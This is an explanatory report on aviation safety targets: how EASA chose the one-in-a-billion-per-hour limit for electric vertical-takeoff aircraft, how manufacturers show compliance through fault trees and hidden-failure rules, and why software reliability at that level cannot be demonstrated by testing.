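Several companies want to fly passengers around cities in aircraft that take off vertically on multiple electric rotors. These aircraft had no accident record from which to derive a limit when the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first airworthiness rules for them in July 2019. *Special Condition VTOL* (Tauszig, 2024) explains how EASA chose one.

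EASA started from what the public expects. It commissioned a survey of 4,000 European residents, in which 37 percent ranked safety among their top three concerns, more than chose any other. The study recommended that these aircraft be as safe as current aviation. EASA set the limit at 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic condition on any aircraft that carries paying passengers or flies over a congested area, a group it calls Category Enhanced. The limit does not depend on the number of seats. For other uses, which it calls Category Basic, the limit varies with the number of passengers:

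| Passengers | European small airplanes | Vertical-takeoff, Basic | Vertical-takeoff, Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10^-6 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 |
| 2 to 6 | 10^-7 | 10^-8 | 10^-9 |
| 7 to 9 | 10^-8 | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |

EASA's Basic limits for vertical-takeoff aircraft are ten times stricter than the limits for small airplanes with the same number of passengers. To justify this, Tauszig quotes the FAA's guidance that its airplane classes reflect historical levels of complexity and could change with new technologies. EASA did not think the record of older small airplanes applied to vertical-takeoff aircraft, because these depend on advanced flight controls and use the same rotors for lift and steering.

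In Tauszig's simulations of flights within a city, a limit of 10^-9 resulted in 0.83 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers, compared with 2.7 for cars, 0.23 for buses and 0.06 for airlines in the European Union. A limit of 10^-7 resulted in 83, which is higher than the 37 for motorcycles and other powered two-wheelers.

Tauszig doesn't list every input, but a total of 10^-7 per hour and a speed of 120 kilometers per hour give 0.83. That total equals a hundred conditions at 10^-9 each, so the simulation may well use the old British count. The slow speed explains much of the gap with airlines. An air taxi at that speed takes more than seven times as long as an airliner to cover the same distance, so the same hourly limit allows more than seven times the risk per kilometer.

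The comparison also favors the air taxi because its figure includes only random system failures, while the figures for the other modes include every cause of death. Tauszig writes that on conventional aircraft, operational causes are thought to worsen the safety level by another factor of ten. If the same were true of air taxis, their figure would be about 8.3, or three times the risk of a car. Real aircraft could do better, since most of their failure conditions should be much less likely than the limit allows.

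EASA concluded that 10^-9 was the loosest limit it could accept for carrying passengers commercially. Tauszig says that a stricter limit would be desirable, but that 10^-9 is the state of the art and smaller probabilities are difficult to analyze. So the limit partly reflects how small a probability engineers can credibly calculate. EASA says it is open to suggestions for other ways of requiring more safety.

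### The case for keeping the number

The best argument for 10^-9 is that designers need a fixed target, and its exact value often makes no difference to what they build. Designers usually make a system more reliable by adding redundant channels, and they can only add whole ones. Suppose a flight lasts ten hours and each channel of a critical system fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If the channels fail independently and all work at takeoff, the chance of losing two on the same flight is one in a million, or 10^-7 per hour, and the chance of losing three is 10^-9, or 10^-10 per hour. The designer would therefore install three channels whether the limit was 10^-8, 10^-9 or 10^-10.

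The limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions are also a factor of a hundred apart, so an error of a factor of two or three in either limit would still leave them clearly separated.

The argument doesn't hold for every design. If each channel failed once in 32,000 hours, two independent channels would give about 10^-9 per hour, and a limit of 10^-10 would force the manufacturer to add a third. The third channel would add a lot of cost and weight, and the need for it would depend on whether somebody in the 1960s assumed a hundred conditions or a thousand.

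The FAA defends the number by citing airliners' safety record. That record is a good reason to keep the limit for airliners, but it is weak evidence that the inputs were right, because designers also followed the ban on catastrophic single failures and relied on redundancy and engineering judgment. Airliners might have been about as safe with a limit of 10^-8 per flight hour.

I think the count of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions is the assumption most worth checking. If the true count is ten times higher, the permitted total risk is too, but the calculation for each condition stays the same, so no individual analysis would reveal the error. An article in Vertical, an aviation magazine, argues for a similar check on the assumptions in individual safety assessments. Authorities may reopen an assessment after an accident, but nobody systematically compares its assumptions with experience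 over the life of the type. The article suggests doing so with operational data, which new aircraft can provide cheaply. Regulators could check the hundred with much less effort, because manufacturers must identify and classify the failure conditions of every type they certify, and regulators could count the catastrophic ones in the assessments they already hold.

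## How does a manufacturer show that a design meets the target?

Flight tests cannot directly show a probability as small as one in a billion per flight hour. Instead, the manufacturer calculates the probability of each catastrophic failure condition from the failure rates of the parts involved, and must convince the regulator that the assumptions behind the calculation are true. The FAA diagrams the process as a V, with evaluation of preliminary designs on the left and of the final design on the right. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes detailed methods in ARP 4754 and ARP 4761, which the FAA accepts but does not require.

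Suppose an electronic system moves an airliner's control surfaces. It has three channels, each with its own sensors, computer and wiring, and any one channel can fly the airplane.

### From functions to failure conditions

The engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what the airplane has to do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They don't yet need to know how the equipment works inside. In the imaginary airliner, one function is to move the control surfaces as the pilots command. Losing it completely would be catastrophic, and so would a violent movement that nobody commanded. These are two failure conditions, each with its own limit of 10^-9 per flight hour.

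The FAA wants manufacturers to do this for the whole airplane and again for each system, because some failure conditions exist only because of a particular system's design. Engineers also look for equipment that could hurt someone without affecting any function, such as a pressure bottle that bursts.

Engineers classify a failure condition by its effects on the airplane, the crew, the passengers and people working nearby on the ground. Bad weather or a long diversion can make the effects worse, and a second system that does the same job can make them milder. Engineers may count on the pilots to respond, but they also have to consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all. When the effects are complicated, engineers may need tests or a simulator to settle the classification.

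Failure conditions that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic together. For example, a crew might easily manage without any one of several functions, but not if a single electrical fault takes them all away. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to look at combinations, especially in airplanes whose systems share computers or power.

The severity of a failure condition determines how much analysis it needs. For a major condition in a system much like one already in service, a review of the design and a good service record are usually enough. A catastrophic condition normally needs a detailed analysis that includes a calculation and engineering judgment. A condition that nobody has listed gets no analysis, so the FAA relies on experienced engineers, and on early discussion with them, to keep the list complete.

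### From parts to a probability

Next, the engineers work upward from the parts. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they identify the ways each component can fail and trace what each failure does to the system. According to the FAA, it is impractical to do this for every part of a modern microcircuit. Engineers can instead analyze blocks of circuitry by function and make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure of a block causes the condition they are worried about.

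Such an assumption can make a large difference. Suppose each channel in the imaginary airliner has a probability of 10^-4 of failing in a one-hour flight, and two channels sending the same wrong command would outvote the third. There are three pairs of channels. If the engineers assume that every failure produces the same wrong command, the probability that this command wins the vote is 3 × 10^-8, thirty times the limit. If they can show that only one failure in twenty produces that command and the rest switch the channel off, the probability drops to about 8 × 10^-11.

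Engineers also work downward from each failure condition by drawing a fault tree, with the condition at the top and the events that could cause it below. They join events with an "or" where any one of them is enough and with an "and" where all of them have to happen. They continue down to component failures with known rates, then list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the condition.

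Losing all three channels takes three failures. If they are independent, the probability is 10^-4 × 10^-4 × 10^-4, or 10^-12, a thousandth of the limit. But if the center and right channels share a power supply that has a 10^-5 probability of failing in the same hour, two failures are enough, one in the left channel and one in the power supply. The probability of that combination is 10^-9, which equals the limit. If all three channels shared the supply, the ban on catastrophic single failures would rule out the design.

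The engineers multiply the probabilities within each combination and add the results. Tye and Lloyd called the probability methods in safety assessments "generally quite simple". An exact total for 30 combinations would need a formula with over a billion terms, according to MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, so engineers often accept the slight overestimate from a plain sum. When the order of failures matters, or the system passes through many intermediate states, the FAA recommends a Markov model, which tracks the probability of each state over time.

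Finally, the manufacturer converts the result to an average probability per flight hour. This doesn't change the result for one-hour flights, but on ten-hour flights the probability for the same hardware rises a hundredfold, to 10^-10 per hour, because after an early channel failure there is more time for the remaining channels to fail. The manufacturer estimates the average flight length from how it expects airlines to use the airplane. For long routes far from any airport, the FAA wants the calculation to use the longest flight with the longest diversion.

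### Checking that the failures are independent

The 10^-12 figure is correct only if the three channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 1 percent of channel failures affect all three at once, perhaps because the computers share a compartment that water can leak into. The probability of losing the whole system is then 1 percent of 10^-4, or 10^-6 per hour, which is a thousand times the limit.

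Adding a fourth channel in the same compartment would not help. It would reduce the probability of all the channels failing separately from 10^-12 to 10^-16, but the probability of the leak disabling them all would still be 10^-6. To get back to 10^-9, the manufacturer would have to make sure that no more than one channel failure in 100,000 affected all the channels. It would be hard to confirm a share that small from service records, because channels with a failure rate of 10^-4 per hour would need a billion hours of operation to fail 100,000 times.

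Manufacturers therefore concentrate on finding and removing shared causes. The single-failure rule gives them another reason to do so. If a leak could plausibly reach all three computers, it counts as a single failure, and the design is unacceptable however rare the leak. The obvious remedy is to put the computers in different places.

The FAA describes three kinds of study for finding shared causes:

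- In a zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the airplane one area at a time and look at what sits next to what. They consider clearances, how installers might route a bundle of wires, the mistakes mechanics could make there, and whether one system's failure could damage its neighbors.
- A particular-risk analysis starts from an event outside the systems, such as a fire, a bird strike, a burst tire, lightning or leaking fluid. Engineers follow its effects wherever they lead.
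- In a common-mode analysis, engineers return to the combinations in the fault tree and check that the failures in each one really are independent. They look for errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance that could affect every channel.

Shared causes can also be something other than physical damage. Several systems may depend on one sensor, or a device that guards against overheating may disconnect more than one of them. Redundant parts that are built the same way and carry the same loads can wear out at about the same time, which affects how often the manufacturer should have mechanics inspect or replace them. On the VC10, the airplane's own movement after one autopilot disconnected was a shared cause.

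The FAA says these studies should show that the channels are independent or that any lack of independence is acceptable. It does not ask for an estimate of the percentage of failures that affect several channels at once. In the example, that percentage affects the result far more than the reliability of the individual channels does, but the usual calculation would leave it at zero if the engineers found no shared cause. The accuracy of a very small calculated probability therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly they searched for one.

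### Failures that nobody notices

So far the example has assumed that all three channels work at takeoff. Suppose the third channel is a backup that does nothing unless the other two fail, and that the crew gets no warning when it breaks. It may then have been broken for many flights. Engineers use the term "exposure time" for the period in which it could have been broken without anyone knowing.

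If mechanics test the backup every 1,000 hours, the probability that it has already failed rises from zero just after a test to almost 10 percent just before the next one, and averages about 5 percent. The probability of losing the other two channels on a one-hour flight is 10^-8, so the probability of losing all three is about 5 × 10^-10. This is within the limit, but 500 times higher than for three channels that the crew checks before every flight. If nobody tested the backup during a life of 50,000 hours, it would almost certainly have failed by the end. The airplane would then be flying on two channels, and the probability of losing both would be ten times the limit.

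The calculation thus depends on the tests being done. If it relies on a particular check, the manufacturer may have to make that check a certification maintenance requirement, which the airline must carry out on schedule. Before 2024, manufacturers did this as industry practice, but according to the FAA, the regulations did not require mandatory inspections for dangerous hidden failures. Since then, manufacturers have had to establish these tasks wherever necessary and list them among the airplane's airworthiness limitations.

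MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the FAA introduced an error when it revised the 2022 draft's formula for averaging hidden failures over many flights. Its author says he helped to write the latest edition of ARP 4761. In the draft, engineers calculated the probability that a part was in a failed state on each flight and averaged over all the flights. The published circular takes one such probability, without specifying the flight, and divides it by the number of flights.

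Even if it means the last flight, the result is roughly how often the failure starts, regardless of how long the airplane flies with it. MathPages gives the example of a hidden failure that arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If each one lasts ten flights before a check finds it, the fleet makes 70 flights that are one failure away from catastrophe. If each lasts 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000 such flights, though the failure rate is the same. This criticism seems right, but the flaw's practical effect may be limited because manufacturers can propose the older method, which European guidance still uses, and the new rule on hidden failures multiplies the failure rate by the exposure time.

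### The 2024 rule on hidden failures

The FAA wrote the new rule partly because some accidents and incidents had occurred under standards that did too little to control hidden failures. The agency said the old regulations allowed it to certify an airplane in which a hidden failure and one more failure could together cause a disaster. Several industry working groups had proposed conflicting limits, so in 2006 the agency asked for a consistent set, which it received in 2010. European regulators adopted their own rule in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA.

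The rule applies to any hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must eliminate such failures as far as practical, for example by adding a monitor that warns the crew. If it can't, it must keep the time a failure can stay hidden as short as practical. The FAA prefers equipment self-tests or pilot checks to maintenance at long intervals. It accepts the time as short enough if the failure rate multiplied by that time is no more than 1 in 1,000, or if the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight.

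The backup channel in the example has a failure rate of 10^-4 per hour, so the 1-in-1,000 criterion would require a test every ten hours. A test every 1,000 hours, which was enough to meet the 10^-9 limit, would miss this criterion by a factor of a hundred.

The FAA first proposed to write the 1-in-1,000 figure into the regulation for all such failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that it would apply even where a catastrophe needed four or five failures. The FAA moved the figure to the guidance as one way of complying. At Garmin's request, it also exempted hidden failures when the failure condition would meet its probability limit even if the hidden failure had already happened. The backup channel would not qualify, because the probability of both remaining channels failing is 10^-8, above the 10^-9 limit.

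The rule is stricter when only two failures stand between the airplane and a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that it would be impractical to make the design tolerate more faults. It must then meet two limits in addition to the usual 10^-9:

- If the hidden failure has already happened, the probability of all the active failures that could complete the catastrophe must be on the order of 10^-5 per hour or less. Active failures are ones that do not stay hidden.
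- For each active failure, the probabilities of all the hidden failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

If the chance that a hidden failure is present is 1 in 1,000, the failure that combines with it can therefore occur at a rate of no more than about 10^-6 per flight hour to meet the overall limit of 10^-9. If that second failure occurs at 10^-5 per flight hour, the chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 10,000.

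The FAA works through a fault tree with seven combinations for an airplane whose flights average 2.5 hours. The table relabels the active failures A to E and the hidden ones V to Z.

| Combination, with failure rates per hour | Probability per flight | Result under the two extra limits |
|---|---|---|
| A (10^-7) and V (4 × 10^-6, checked every 1,000 hours) | 1.0 × 10^-9 | Fails, because V reaches 4 in 1,000 |
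| B (2 × 10^-5) and W (10^-6, checked every 10 hours) | 5.0 × 10^-10 | Fails, because B and C are too likely once W has failed |
| C (10^-5) and W | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Fails for the same reason |
| C and X (10^-6, checked every 10 hours) | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Passes |
| B and D (10^-6) | 1.3 × 10^-10 | Limits do not apply, because neither failure is hidden |
| E (6.5 × 10^-7) and Y (10^-7, checked every 10 hours) | 1.6 × 10^-12 | Passes |
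| B, V and Z (5 × 10^-6, checked every 100 hours) | 1.0 × 10^-10 | Limits do not apply, because it takes three failures |

The probabilities of the seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 9 × 10^-10 per hour, so the condition meets the one-in-a-billion limit. Three of the combinations still break the new rule. In its table, the FAA treats some per-flight probabilities as if they were per hour, but using hourly rates gives the same results.

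The manufacturer could fix the first combination by checking V every 250 hours. Checking W more often would help only if the check happened before every flight, so that a failure could no longer stay hidden from one flight to the next. Otherwise the manufacturer would have to make B and C less likely or add another layer of protection.

### Where the failure rates come from

The FAA tells engineers to base a part's failure rate on service history where they have it, from the same or similar parts in the same or similar conditions. The rate should cover all causes of failure and reflect the middle of the part's life, when the rate is roughly constant. New parts fail more often because of manufacturing defects, and old ones because they wear out. Engineers deal with wear by setting a time at which airlines must replace the part.

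For parts without a service record, engineers can turn to published data. Bond's survey of the process covers sources including the US military's handbook for electronic equipment, a similar method from the telecommunications company Telcordia, and a database of non-electronic parts. He warns that equipment in service can turn out less reliable than its designers expected. He proposes a shared industry database that would use reports from airlines to keep recalculating each system's safety after certification.

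Errors in the rates grow when engineers multiply them. If each of three channels fails twice as often as predicted, all three will fail together eight times as often. In a three-channel design at the limit, channels that failed 44 percent more often than predicted would use up the FAA's factor-of-three tolerance.

The imaginary airliner has much more margin. Its channels could fail ten times as often as predicted, and the probability of three independent failures would still be only 10^-9. This makes the design not very sensitive to errors in the failure rates, so the assumption that matters most is that the channels fail independently.

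The margin is also useful when data are scarce. If a manufacturer can't validate data the result depends on, the FAA wants extra conservatism in the design or the analysis, or proof that the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion. Service data can justify relaxing the conservatism later, for example by lengthening the time between checks.

### Why a calculation alone is not enough

The FAA says it does not rely on the calculation alone because the analytical process is variable and uncertain. Its circular lists what can vary, including failure rates, exposure times, the independence of faults and how engineers think a part can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, recommended that the FAA make sure manufacturers fully identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods when they use new technology. The FAA wrote the new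 guidance partly in response.

Even the FAA's published figures can differ widely. For the probability that a flight gets into a situation where the pilots need a stall warning, the FAA lists 10^-2 per flight from in-service observation and 4 × 10^-6 from a 2017 report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. If the warning system had a 10^-4 probability of being broken on a flight, the chance of needing it and not having it would be one in a million with the first figure and about one in 2.5 billion with the second. A manufacturer that used only the arithmetic could miss the 10^-9 limit by a factor of 1,000 or meet it, depending on which figure it chose.

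A fault tree also contains only the failures that someone thought to include. The FAA warns that a list of the most common ways a part can fail may miss an obscure one that defeats the protection, such as a signal wire that shorts intermittently in a way the monitor fails to detect. Mistakes in requirements or design are even harder to include, because a mistake has no failure rate and may be present in every channel from the start. Engineers have a separate method for these mistakes, which matters most for software.

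For these reasons the FAA starts from a design that can survive failures and uses the calculation to check it. Its circular lists eleven principles for such a design, including isolating systems from one another, warning the crew, making parts easy to check, limiting the damage a failure can do, and leaving margins for unforeseen conditions. According to the circular, one principle alone is seldom enough.

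## Why has the target never been shown by testing?

To show by direct test that a failure condition occurs no more than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would have to run the system for about three billion hours without a failure. That would take a single airplane about 342,000 years. With hardware, engineers can test the parts and calculate the rest using fault trees. Nobody has found an equally good method for software, so most of the debate about the limits of testing concerns it.

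### How long the test would take

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate, so that each hour carries the same small chance of failure regardless of what came before. At a rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(-λt), where e is about 2.718. A system that misses the limit may still pass a test by luck, so the test has to be long enough to make that unlikely. For 95 percent confidence, a system exactly at the limit must have no more than a 5 percent chance of a clean run. Setting e^(-λt) equal to 1 minus the confidence gives the length of the test:

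t = -ln(1 - confidence) / λ

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction is about 3.0 at 95 percent confidence and 4.6 at 99 percent, so a limit of 10^-9 per hour takes 3.0 × 10^9 or 4.6 × 10^9 hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the same two figures from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. In that standard, they are the failure-free hours an existing program needs to qualify for the highest safety level.

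The formula depends only on the total number of test hours, so a manufacturer can shorten the test by running many copies at once. The table applies the formula to the four limits on the FAA's severity scale, at 95 percent confidence and with every copy running day and night.

| Severity | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours | One copy | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
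| Major | 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,420 years | 4 months |
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

Even a system that meets the limit could easily fail the test in the last row. A system exactly at the limit would pass only 5 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a system would need a true failure rate of about 1.7 × 10^-11 per hour, nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

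A shorter test supports the same claim with less confidence. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, gives the example of a system that responds correctly to 4,602 demands in a row. An assessor can then be 99 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, 90 percent confident that it fails less than once in 2,000, or 50 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 6,700. By the same arithmetic, a million hours without failure gives 0.1 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour. Littlewood asked his audience whether they would be happy to fly if the regulator had that much confidence in the flight control software.

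Single parts can be tested in a manageable time. In the imaginary airliner of the last section, each flight control channel had a failure rate of 10^-4 per hour. Running ten copies of a channel for four months without a failure could confirm that the rate is no higher than that. But the figure of 10^-12 for losing all three channels holds only if they fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli called this a reasonable assumption for hardware with separate power supplies and good shielding, but added that nobody could prove or test it.

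Butler and Finelli also worked out test times for a complete system with a 10^-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. That is 10^-10 per hour, ten times stricter than the aviation limit. The average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that testers of fault-tolerant systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

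A single failure is also poor evidence of a system's failure rate. Butler and Finelli considered a test that stops at the first failure and wrongly rejects a good system only 5 percent of the time. That test would accept a system with ten times the target failure rate more than half the time. Waiting for three failures would cut that chance to about 1 percent, but the test would take 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system.

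### Whether software has a failure rate

Software doesn't wear out, and a bug that causes a failure in certain circumstances will cause it whenever they recur. The usual reason for giving software a failure rate anyway is that those circumstances arise at random. Rushby, in *High-Assurance SW*, concludes that there is a probability of encountering circumstances that set off a bug, and so a probability of failure. Butler and Finelli likewise treat a flight control program as receiving at least ten inputs a second, each with the same tiny chance of producing an error.

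Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption that this chance stays the same. One of their example programs adds one to a counter each time it runs, but the counter can hold numbers only up to 65,535. The program works correctly 65,535 times and fails the next time. Another of their programs mishandles February 29. If it started running on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of February 28, 2020, and failed the next day.

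Such bugs also make tests of parallel copies unreliable. If the program with the counter ran ten times a second, it would fail after about 1.8 hours. A billion copies could each run for one hour, giving a billion hours without a failure, although no copy could complete a two-hour flight.

So three billion failure-free hours are enough only if the tests reproduce the length and history of real flights. Daniels and Tudor think the assumption can hold in special cases, such as a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Their criticism strengthens the case against testing, because the test is already too long and might still give the wrong answer.

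### Fixing bugs along the way

When a test reveals a bug, programmers usually fix it and continue testing, so failures become less frequent. Engineers can fit a formula called a reliability growth model to this trend and use it to estimate the failure rate after the latest fix. In principle, this could save time, because nobody has to test the final version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried the idea on data from six programs in an earlier NASA experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input dropped from 0.98 to 0.00077 as programmers removed six bugs. On the fitted line, each further repair reduced the rate by a factor of about four. To meet the requirement of 10^-9 per ten-hour mission with ten inputs a second, the program could fail on no more than one input in about 3.6 × 10^14. The fitted line reaches that rate after 23 repairs.

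But the testers have to find the 23rd bug before they can repair it. At the predicted rate, it would appear about once in 10^14 inputs, so they would wait 340,000 years for that bug alone. The waits for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. For the first program, the growth model therefore shortens the test to roughly a third of the 1.14 million years needed without it. Even that reduction assumes that a trend observed over six bugs continues unchanged while the failure rate falls by another factor of more than 300 billion.

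Later bugs take longer to find because the ones that cause frequent failures show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with failure data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and total testing time was 22 times that average. After 130 failures, the estimated average had risen to 1,054 units, but total testing time was 70 times the new average.

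They also cite a study by Adams of some large systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood later put the share in Adams's study at more than 60 percent. A fault that causes an error once in 5,000 years has a rate of about 2.3 × 10^-8 per hour. If the result were catastrophic, the rate from that one fault would be about 23 times the aviation limit.

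A repair can also introduce a new bug. Most growth models assume that repairs work, or average out the occasional bad one. That simplification is tolerable for ordinary software, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on the damage a bad repair can do. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure, which brings back the original problem of needing very long tests.

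### Several versions of the same program

Redundant channels work well for hardware, so engineers have tried the same approach with software. In N-version programming, separate teams write different programs to the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. If the versions fail independently, engineers can measure the failure rate of each one in a feasible test and calculate the rate for the whole system.

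Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each wrong once in a million runs, with the output decided by majority vote. The vote goes wrong when two versions are wrong together. If the versions fail independently, this happens in about three runs in a trillion, so at one run per second the probability of failure in an hour is about 10^-8. Without the assumption of independence, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10^-2.

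Testing cannot settle which of these it is. The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so it fails at least as often as any one pair fails together. To show that the system meets a limit of 10^-9 per hour, engineers would have to show that each pair's joint failures are at least that rare, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that the true rate of joint failures is 10^-7 per hour. In 100 years of testing, engineers would have only about an 8 percent chance of seeing a joint failure. If they saw none, they might well conclude that the versions fail independently and calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, which would be more than 300 times too low.

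Experiments on less reliable programs have found that versions tend to fail together. In the most famous, Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Joint failures were so much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently that Knight and Leveson rejected that hypothesis with 99 percent confidence.

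Voting still helped. Daniels and Tudor report that Hatton reanalyzed the same data and found that a vote among three versions was, on average, five to nine times more reliable than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been nearly 500 times more reliable at the experiment's average failure rate.

One explanation for shared failures, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each version fails on 1 percent of those, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 10,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in 100 million, but they fail together on 1 in a million, even if neither team has influenced the other. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the way the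 teams work would not reduce these shared failures much.

Cost used to be another obstacle to writing several versions. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with the idea again because large language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. Lower costs do not solve the problem that Butler and Finelli identified, because engineers still have to know how often the versions fail together.

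Butler and Finelli did not think experiments could instead produce a general formula for joint failures. To check such a formula for extremely reliable software, researchers would have to test a large sample of multi-version programs for more than 100,000 years each. An experiment on less reliable programs can refute independence, but it cannot confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

### Predicting from a clean record

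Littlewood and Strigini studied what an observer should believe after seeing a program run for some time without failing. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. To represent an observer who knows nothing, they gave all possible failure rates equal weight. After t0 hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will run for another t hours without one is

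t0 / (t0 + t)

If t equals t0, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is about 9 percent. To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours without a failure, it would need to have already run for a billion.

Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, applies the same reasoning to the Airbus A320 family, whose flight controls run on software. He assumes the family has flown 10^8 hours without a catastrophic software failure. On that record alone, the chance of another 10^8 hours without one is about 50 percent, and he has very little confidence that the fleet would complete the 10^9 hours that might remain in its life without one. By the formula, that chance is about 9 percent.

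The choice of prior for an ignorant observer is disputable, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that theirs is rather unrealistic. But they argue that no reasonable prior closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. The classical formula at the start of this section and the Bayesian one usually agree to within a factor of ten, unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

### Faster tests and simulated flights

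Engineers can shorten tests of mechanical parts by raising the temperature, load or vibration, because a part that survives a harsh environment will normally last longer in a mild one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this seldom works for software, because software usually fails from a particular combination of events, not from too much of a measurable stress.

Testers can, however, feed a program its inputs faster than they would arrive in service. Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for their ten-hour mission, assuming each test took a tenth of a second. A system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing, and one that receives an input a day would need 1.3 years. At one input a minute, testing would take 1,900 years, and at ten a second, as in flight controls, it would take the full 1.14 million. Even the short times are optimistic, because systems with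 infrequent inputs tend to do more computing on each one and testers have to check every answer.

Computers are much more powerful than they were in 1993. If engineers ran 10,000 simulated copies of a system at a thousand times real speed, they would finish three billion hours of testing in less than two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in their review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. They argue that the main doubts are now about the test itself, including whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the oracle, which decides if each answer is correct, ever accepts a wrong one.

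These doubts limit what the test can show, however long it runs. Suppose engineers are 99 percent sure that a simulator reproduces real flights faithfully, and that if it does not, the system's true failure rate is 10^-6 per hour. Averaged over the two possibilities, they should expect a failure rate of at least 10^-8 per hour, ten times the limit. More simulated hours would not lower that rate, because the doubt is about the simulator.

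A test run without failures can even reduce confidence. Littlewood describes an assessor who starts out 99.6 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The system then passes more than 17,000 tests without a failure, and the assessor's confidence drops to 67 percent. The clean run could mean that the system is excellent, or that the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, is missing errors. An assessor who thinks a project with a bad oracle is also more likely to have a bad system can therefore lose confidence in the system. Littlewood wasn't sure how often real assessors hold beliefs like these, but he thought it would be difficult to rule them out.

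### Service records

Airlines fly far more hours than any test program, but even a large fleet's service record is too short to show that the target has been met. The imaginary fleet of a thousand airplanes from earlier in this report flies 90 million hours before it retires. If a particular failure condition never occurs in those hours, we can be 95 percent confident only that its rate is below about 3.3 × 10^-8 per hour, which is 33 times the target. A condition ten times more likely than the rules allow would have about a 40 percent chance of never appearing.

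A service record also comes too late for the first airplanes of a new type, because the regulator has to decide before the type carries passengers. Manufacturers can point to an earlier model, but they have to assume that the new system is similar enough for the earlier record to apply. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They ask whether building a system for automatic landing is similar to building one for flight controls.

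The conditions of use have to match as well. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change from the way Ariane 4 flew had a catastrophic effect on the software's behavior. They argue that a reliability claim holds only for the same version of the program, on the same hardware, used in the same way. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, partly addresses this by adjusting an upper limit on the failure rate according to how often each part of the program would run under the new conditions. In some cases he can derive a limit that holds for any pattern of use.

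Manufacturers often improve a product in small steps, which can build trust in mechanical equipment. If engineers replace the weakest part with a better one and leave the rest alone, the whole should become more reliable. But Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where a repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

The strongest argument from experience uses the record of a whole development method instead of a single program. Daniels and Tudor write that, in nearly 30 years, nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to incorrect implementation of requirements in software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B. They think this makes the situation better than Littlewood and Strigini believed in 1993.

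The record is good evidence that the method works, but it leaves out accidents in which the requirements themselves were dangerous. Daniels and Tudor count the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, among these. A new program can also be worse than earlier ones in ways that would not show up in the record.

Littlewood and Strigini quantified this last problem. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent would take 998 successes. The calculation also assumes that the earlier programs really did achieve the required reliability, which is hard to establish.

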